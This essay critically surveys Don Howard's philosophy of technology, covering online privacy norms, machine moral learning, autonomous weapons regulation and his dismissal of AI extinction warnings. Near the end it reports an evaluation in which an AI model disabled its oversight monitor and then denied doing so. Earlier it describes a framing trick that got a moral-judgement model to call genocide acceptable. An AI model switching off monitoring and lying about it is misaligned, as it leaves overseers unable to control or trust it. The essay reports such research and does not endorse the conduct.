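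Howard's best evidence is a change he saw among people who research family history online. They used to exchange files that contained the birth dates of living people and the social security numbers of the recently dead. When they realised that identity thieves were collecting these details, the more careful members left them out, others followed, and people stopped sharing with those who did not. The change required no new law. Howard saw little chance of legislation in the United States, but he thinks companies could likewise improve their security through published norms and the example of the best firms.

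He predicted that no structure of international law would secure privacy or access online, which was too pessimistic about law. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention, in force since 2004, already required its members to criminalize hacking and help with each other's investigations, although Russia and China stayed out. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader treaty on cybercrime. These treaties do not guarantee privacy or access, but they show that states can agree on some common rules and ways to enforce them.

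A more serious problem is that exclusion was a real penalty for the family historians because they wanted to go on exchanging files. An identity thief who is shut out can come back under another name, and a government's hackers do not care what their targets think of them. Floridi and Taddeo point out in their introduction to *The Ethics of Information Warfare* that it may be impossible to trace a cyber attack to its author, in which case nobody knows whom to shame or exclude. Howard himself wrote in the same book that virtue "struggles to survive in a vicious world". His approach can still guide how people treat others in their own communities and how armed forces restrain their own operators, but against anonymous attackers it has to rely on technical defences and police work.

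One way to reach hostile states is to build a community that includes some of their citizens. In August 2013 Howard gave a keynote lecture in Canberra titled "A Cyber Pugwash Movement". The original Pugwash conferences began in 1957 in Pugwash, a Canadian village, two years after Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists to discuss the danger of nuclear war. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there privately, and many historians credit these meetings with helping prepare the way for arms control treaties. A cyber version would presumably bring together security experts from rival countries. It would face an extra difficulty, because criminals and small groups can also develop cyber weapons, whereas nuclear weapons needed large state programmes whose leading physicists often knew one another.

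### Howard and Vallor

In 2016 Shannon Vallor, an American philosopher who had spoken at the 2014 conference, published *Technology and the Virtues*, the best-known book on virtue and technology. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Vallor argues that rapid technological change makes virtues both more necessary and harder to develop. She draws on Aristotle and the Confucian and Buddhist traditions to describe the character people now need.

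Howard commented on the book at a meeting of the American Philosophical Association in March 2017 and published his paper the following year. He praised its use of traditions from outside the West but argued that Vallor should also examine the civic virtues of the groups that make, sell, buy and regulate technology. He called the most important of these virtues "Socratism", the habit of regularly questioning what one's community is doing and why. Volkswagen's diesel scandal shows why this habit might matter. Engineers there gave cars software that detected an emissions test and reduced pollution only during the test. Loyalty and teamwork would have made such a scheme easier to carry out, while a habit of asking what the software was for might have stopped it.

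Vallor replied that she embraced the proposal, so the two differ mainly in emphasis. Neither can easily say what people should do when their communities disagree. A software engineer belongs to a company, a profession and a country, and each may expect something different. Socratism would make the engineer notice the conflict, but would not settle which community should take priority. In a March 2019 interview in Athenaeum Review, *From Einstein's Philosophy to the Ethics of High Technology*, Howard discussed overlapping communities and protests by technology workers against a Pentagon contract.

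### Why technology ethics concentrates on harm

Howard also thinks that his new field pays too much attention to danger. In *Whence and W(h)ither Technology Ethics*, a chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Technology*, Howard (2021) attributes this to several causes, including the environmental crisis, the Vietnam War and the field's origins in continental European philosophy. The German philosopher Martin Heidegger had argued that modern technology leads people to see the whole world as a stock of resources. Howard regards Heidegger's critique of technology as heavily ideological.

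Howard often argues that people have a duty to build a technology. In writing, he called driverless cars a "moral imperative" in 2013 and used the same phrase for nuclear energy in 2020. In 2016 he lectured in Darmstadt on a "positive engineering ethics". Ethicists who look only for risks can overlook the harm of doing without a technology, such as the deaths that safer cars would prevent. But the emphasis on risk also has a practical justification, since companies have commercial reasons to advertise their products' benefits and fewer reasons to look for the harms.

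In a January 2020 essay for AI and Faith, Howard wrote that he wanted ethics to become part of the everyday work of companies and regulators, instead of having "carping philosophers" criticise from outside. Notre Dame had opened its Technology Ethics Center the previous September, and Howard became an affiliate. He reported in the essay that the university planned up to fifteen appointments connected with the center and expected a large gift from a technology company. He called such corporate support a happy development. This support gives ethicists access to the people who design products, but it may also make them slower to say that a company should not build a product.

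## Robots, autonomous weapons and the risks of AI

Howard wanted cyber operators to train until they responded well by habit. Between 2014 and 2017 he and Ioan Muntean, a philosopher of science, asked whether a machine could acquire moral habits in a similar way. Howard used their answer in his case for autonomous weapons, because such weapons will be used in situations that nobody wrote a rule for.

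### Teaching a machine moral habits

An artificial moral agent is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account in its choices. Many designers program it with moral rules or a formula for adding up good and bad consequences. Howard and Muntean wanted the machine to learn from examples of human behaviour instead. They drew on the philosopher Julia Annas's idea that a virtue resembles a practical skill, which people acquire by practice and can then use in new circumstances. They were also sympathetic to moral particularism, the view that the same consideration may count in favour of one act and against another. For instance, pleasure usually counts in an act's favour, but not when a bully enjoys hurting someone.

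The method combines two techniques, neural networks and evolutionary selection. In outline, it works like this:

  1. Researchers describe each case as a list of numbers, which might record how many people are in danger and what the rescuer wants. They attach a human verdict: right, wrong or neutral.
  2. A neural network, which consists of simple units joined by links of adjustable strength, turns each list into a verdict of its own. A training program compares the two verdicts and adjusts the links to reduce the errors.
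  3. A second program produces many such networks, with different links, layouts and ways of learning. It scores them, discards the worst, and makes new ones by combining and slightly altering the best.
  4. After many rounds, the surviving network should give sensible verdicts on cases it has never met.

The surviving network has a settled way of responding, though nobody has written a moral rule into it. Howard and Muntean regard this disposition as the machine counterpart of a virtue.

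They carried out only part of this plan. In *Artificial moral agents* (2014), they called their evolutionary model "only prospective at this stage". *A minimalist model of the artificial autonomous moral agent (AAMA)* (2016) set out the classification into right, wrong and neutral and recommended evolving the networks. *Artificial Moral Cognition* (2017) provided the worked example. It derives from a 1974 metaphor by the biologist Garrett Hardin, who compared a rich country to a lifeboat with fifty people aboard, room for ten more and a hundred swimmers asking to get in. According to the paper's notes, the data can indicate that a rescuer takes bribes or wants the passengers' possessions. The model learned only from cases that already had verdicts.

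Howard and Muntean offered their code and data on request, and briefly assessed an extension to NEAT, a method that starts with small networks and adds units and links as they evolve. Neither the chapter's abstract nor its notes give a figure for how often the network judged new cases correctly. Even a high score would have shown only that its answers matched the verdicts people had supplied. Evolutionary selection has the same limitation, because the people who choose the scoring system decide which responses count as good.

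Howard responds to the complaint that people disagree about what morality to teach robots by saying that moral diversity is as valuable among robots as among humans. He thinks a Saudi health-care robot might rightly have different habits from a European one about viewing unveiled bodies. In war, he says, states have already agreed on the law. But that agreement leaves a good deal open. For example, the law forbids attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm relative to the expected military advantage, and no treaty specifies how many deaths are excessive.

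In *Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022), the philosopher Jakob Stenseke found the project promising in theory but objected that it becomes "a costly search problem of infinite dimensions". If a network's links, layout and learning method can all vary, the number of possible networks is unlimited, and each one takes time to train and test.

Machines have since learned moral verdicts from examples without evolution. In 2021 researchers at the Allen Institute for AI trained a language model called Delphi on about 1.7 million human moral judgements. It matched people's verdicts in roughly nine out of ten test cases. Yet users soon got it to call genocide acceptable by adding that everyone would be happy about it. A model that usually agrees with people can therefore still make errors that no sane person would make, and such errors matter a great deal in an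 armed machine.

### Arkin's objection

The roboticist Ronald Arkin had objected to this kind of learning in his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. A trained network stores what it has learned in thousands or more link strengths, none of which means anything on its own. The robot therefore cannot reconstruct why it made a choice, and its operator cannot reliably predict what it will do. Arkin thought a moral machine should at least be able to justify its choices.

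Howard replied in *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems* (2023) that people are somewhat unpredictable too, and that when pressed for reasons they produce "after-the-fact rationalizations". He asked why we should demand more of robots, and pointed to research on explaining a network's output.

This reply is fair about justification but weaker about prediction. Armies have long experience of how frightened or exhausted soldiers behave, and can question and punish them, but they have much less experience of how a network fails, and every copy may fail in the same way on the same day. An invented explanation also would not much help investigators trying to prevent a second accident.

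In 2014, Howard and the roboticist Laurel Riek proposed a code of ethics for people who design robots that interact with humans. They called for programming that is as transparent as is reasonable and an obvious way to switch a robot off, and they described predictable behaviour as desirable.

If machines can make moral judgements, people may have obligations to them. Howard addressed robot rights in an April 2018 essay for NBC, whose title states that the correct question is whether humans really have rights. Six months earlier, Saudi Arabia had announced that it was granting citizenship to a talking robot called Sophia, while Saudi women still needed a male guardian's permission to travel abroad.

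### Better than the average soldier

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Howard's main work on the subject is *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Weapons* (2022); a 2023 article is a shorter version. He wrote both during a project on military AI and virtue ethics that ran at the Peace Research Institute Oslo from January 2020 to December 2023. A 2024 paper for the institute, with five co-authors including Robert Latiff, deals with AI in military planning and operations.

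Howard adopts Arkin's standard that an autonomous weapon has to be morally better than the average human soldier, not morally perfect. Arkin's main evidence about soldiers was a US Army survey from the Iraq War, in which about one in ten soldiers and marines admitted hitting or kicking a civilian, or damaging property, when it was unnecessary. Robots do not feel fear, fatigue or anger at a friend's death. They can also hold their fire in uncertain situations where a soldier might have to shoot in self-defence.

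In Arkin's design, a filter checks the robot's choice of target against the laws of war and the orders for the mission before the robot can fire. The robot may fire only if its orders require it and no rule forbids it. If it cannot identify the target, it does not fire. Howard calls this filter the "Ethical Adaptor", but Arkin calls it the ethical governor. Arkin's ethical adaptor works mostly after an attack. If the attack causes more damage than expected, the adaptor raises a value that Arkin calls guilt and restricts the weapons the robot may use from then on.

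Howard's main example is the American attack of October 2015 on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. He argues that a drone built to Arkin's design "simply would not have fired at the hospital", because its orders would have included the coordinates of protected sites. It would also have warned a human who tried to override it.

The US military's investigation, released in 2016, makes this less certain. The aircraft had taken off in a hurry without the list of protected sites, and the crew mistook the hospital for a nearby building they believed the Taliban held. A drone launched in the same hurry might have lacked the list too. It might still have held its fire, but only if its software could detect that the target identification was uncertain. An air force could also fit the same filter to an aircraft with a human crew. Kunduz is a good argument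 for automatic checks on firing, but a much weaker one for removing the person who decides to fire.

Critics also worry that flying armed drones by remote control dehumanises the operators. Howard reports that one of his engineering students suggested removing the operators for that reason. He liked the argument but rejected its premise. Drone operators often watch a target for hours and see his wife and children, whereas an artillery officer may never see the people he kills. Howard thinks this helps explain the high rates of post-traumatic stress reported among drone operators.

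Howard answers the objection that machines cannot tell soldiers from civilians by arguing that only research can settle what is technically possible, and that the difficulty depends on the task. A large red cross on a roof, for example, is fairly easy to recognise. He accepts that no set of rules covers every situation, so he wants to add learned moral habits to Arkin's filter.

### Who answers for the machine?

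Even if autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes than soldiers, one could still object that humans may no longer be accountable for what the weapons do, and that delegating decisions about life and death to machines may undermine human dignity. The political scientist Michael Horowitz treats both issues as central to the debate.

Suppose an autonomous sentry shoots a family at a checkpoint. The commander had good test results and no reason to expect the shooting. The programmers trained the sentry but could not have foreseen what it did, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that the humans remain responsible because the machine acts within limits they set, although they have "no ability to control or intercede" in its decision. He thinks a machine with real autonomy would be no better, because it could reflect on its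 instructions and reject them, so no army could rely on it.

Howard could reply that officers already answer for soldiers whose behaviour they cannot fully predict. But a soldier who commits a war crime is also guilty himself, and replacing him with a machine leaves only people who did not choose the act. States could agree to pay compensation regardless of fault, as many legal systems require of the owners of dangerous animals. That would compensate the victim's family, but it would still be unclear whom to blame. The difficulty of assigning blame is an especially serious objection to Howard's proposal, because the more a weapon relies on learned habits, the less its makers can foresee what it will do.

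The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes the argument about dignity in *Robots and Respect*. He grants that the case for autonomous targeting is stronger than critics usually admit, at least in restricted settings, but still finds something ethically wrong with it. He thinks respect for an enemy requires at least a minimal relationship between the person who kills and the person who dies. Howard's comparison with artillery partly answers this, since a gunner firing at a map reference hardly has such a relationship either. But the gunner or his commander has at least decided that someone should die there. It is hard to say whether that decision honours the victim at all, and people who think only the number of wrongful deaths matters will see no reason to require a human to make it.

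### Article 36 and the Geneva talks

Instead of a ban, Howard proposes building on existing law. Article 36 of Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires each state party to check whether a new weapon would break international law. Howard wants government experts to agree on what an autonomous weapon must be able to do to pass such a review, and how to test it. The weapon would have to recognize protected symbols and fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and weigh civilian harm against military advantage.

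The requirements would vary with the weapon's use. Howard contrasts Britain's Brimstone missile with an autonomous sentry at a checkpoint. In its autonomous mode, Brimstone searches a limited area chosen in advance, and he says it needs only to distinguish vehicles such as tanks from passenger cars. The sentry would have to make much harder distinctions, such as whether a driver is attacking or the car's brakes have failed.

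States would demonstrate a weapon's performance in realistic trials, much as manufacturers do for aircraft control systems, then file a certificate with the United Nations or the Red Cross. They would not have to reveal their designs. Howard notes that arms makers already like to show off their products at trade fairs.

He overstates how widely the protocol applies. He correctly gives the number of parties as 174 and says that the United States, Iran and Pakistan signed without ratifying, but he is wrong that every other major nation, including all members of NATO, has ratified it. India, Israel and Turkey have not signed it, and Turkey is in NATO. Israel and Turkey are also leading makers of armed drones, so their absence matters for this proposal. A state can still carry out reviews without ratifying, as the United States does.

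Howard also acknowledges that few states say they regularly carry out reviews, that some reviews are perfunctory, and that a government can avoid one by calling a weapon a modification of an old one. He hopes that public discussion of the rules will gradually create pressure to comply. His own work with Muntean raises a harder problem, because a test is informative only if the weapon later behaves as it did in the trial, and a machine that goes on learning may not. An enemy will also look for situations the testers left out, which aircraft engineers do not usually have to plan for. Howard's regulatory plan therefore suits Arkin's fixed rules better than the moral learner Howard would prefer to build.

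Howard was confident that a ban on autonomous weapons would fail. Human Rights Watch had called for one in 2012, and talks on the weapons began in Geneva in 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons. By 2016 campaigners were putting more emphasis on "meaningful human control", a phrase he considers muddled. He wrote that the major powers would obviously never accept a ban, and that insisting on one had wasted nearly ten years.

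Howard reports that the American representative in Geneva repeated in December 2021 that the United States would not support a ban, but added that a non-binding code of conduct might be appropriate. In November 2023 the governments meeting in Geneva asked their group of experts to formulate elements of an international instrument, without settling its legal form. In November 2026 they agreed to start drafting rules, but again left open whether these will be legally binding.

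Howard's forecast has held so far, since no major military power has accepted a general ban. His complaint about wasted time is harder to judge. The talks have led to the kind of drafting he wanted, and governments might have felt little pressure to hold them without the campaign for a ban.

### Apocalypse as an argument

Howard is confident in well-designed machines and impatient with warnings that AI could destroy humanity. His *Apocalyptomania* (2017) answered Elon Musk, who had just told American state governors that AI was an existential risk. Howard pointed out how badly people forecast technology. A report commissioned by President Roosevelt in 1937 missed nuclear energy, radar, antibiotics and computers, although the science behind nearly everything it missed already existed. Howard also argued that companies were building AI only for particular tasks, such as driving or translation,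 because that was where the demand was. He thought talk of apocalypse distracted people from surveillance, unemployment and autonomous weapons.

His main logical objection is to what he later called the "apocalyptic fallacy". Suppose a technology brings a benefit B, but has a probability p of causing a catastrophe with loss L. Its expected value is

(1 − p) × B − p × L

If L is infinite, the result is minus infinity however small p is, and no benefit can make up for it. Since every innovation carries some tiny chance of disaster, the same reasoning would rule out every innovation.

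Howard is right about infinite losses, but a person can worry about extinction without assuming one. If extinction would mean eight billion deaths and its probability is one in a thousand, the expected loss is eight million deaths, which one can weigh against benefits in the ordinary way. Not everyone who worries thinks the probability is tiny, either. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues found a median estimate of 5 per cent for human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Such estimates may be poor, but they don't commit the fallacy Howard describes.

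*AI vs The Bomb* (2023) responded to a statement by the Center for AI Safety, signed by many industry leaders and researchers, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Howard argued that scientists know how nuclear weapons could cause a global catastrophe, through blast, fallout and smoke that blocks the sun, but have no comparable science for an AI apocalypse. He also mocked Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, for comparing his company to the Manhattan Project. The builders of the atomic bomb, he wrote, had a clear goal and feared that Hitler would build one first, whereas AI developers could not define the general intelligence they were trying to build.

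The demand for a mechanism is reasonable, but Howard applies it unevenly. In the same essay he says that unchecked warming is "guaranteed" to make the Earth uninhabitable, and that climate scientists almost unanimously agree. They do agree that it would do enormous harm, but not that it would make the planet uninhabitable. The forecasting failures he listed in 2017 are also a reason to doubt confident reassurances, since the experts of 1937 failed to foresee dangers as well as benefits.

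Howard had made a similar complaint about biology. In 2014 he and the microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and Michael Imperiale wrote two papers on "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, to learn how a pandemic might start. In one, they criticised the use of the apocalypse as a "rhetorical device" in the debate over this research, and Howard cited that paper in 2017 as dealing with the same error. The two cases differ by the standard he set in 2023, because a mechanism for disaster is well established for viruses. Researchers know how influenza spreads and that the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people. The dispute is mainly over how likely an escape is and how much the experiments teach, and describing a vivid worst case doesn't help answer either question.

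Howard's weakest premise, in hindsight, is that nobody was trying to build general AI. It was already wrong in 2017, since DeepMind and OpenAI had both announced that aim. DeepMind also built the program that beat the Go champions, which Howard attributed to Microsoft. By 2026 the leading systems were general-purpose, and a single model could translate, write software and answer medical questions.

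Later tests of AI models bear on Howard's claim about evidence. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, told OpenAI's o1 model to pursue a goal at all costs and let it discover that a monitoring system stood in the way. In a small share of runs, o1 switched the monitoring off, and it usually denied this when questioned afterwards. Such behavior is far from causing human extinction, but it gives researchers something to study besides films and thought experiments.

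Howard never opposed regulation, and he praised the European Union's AI Act for addressing specific risks. He was premature in writing of its rules that "now we have them", since in June 2023 the European Parliament had only adopted its negotiating position. The act became law the following year. An agent that switches off its own monitoring is one such specific risk, and regulators can address it without first deciding whether AI could end human life.
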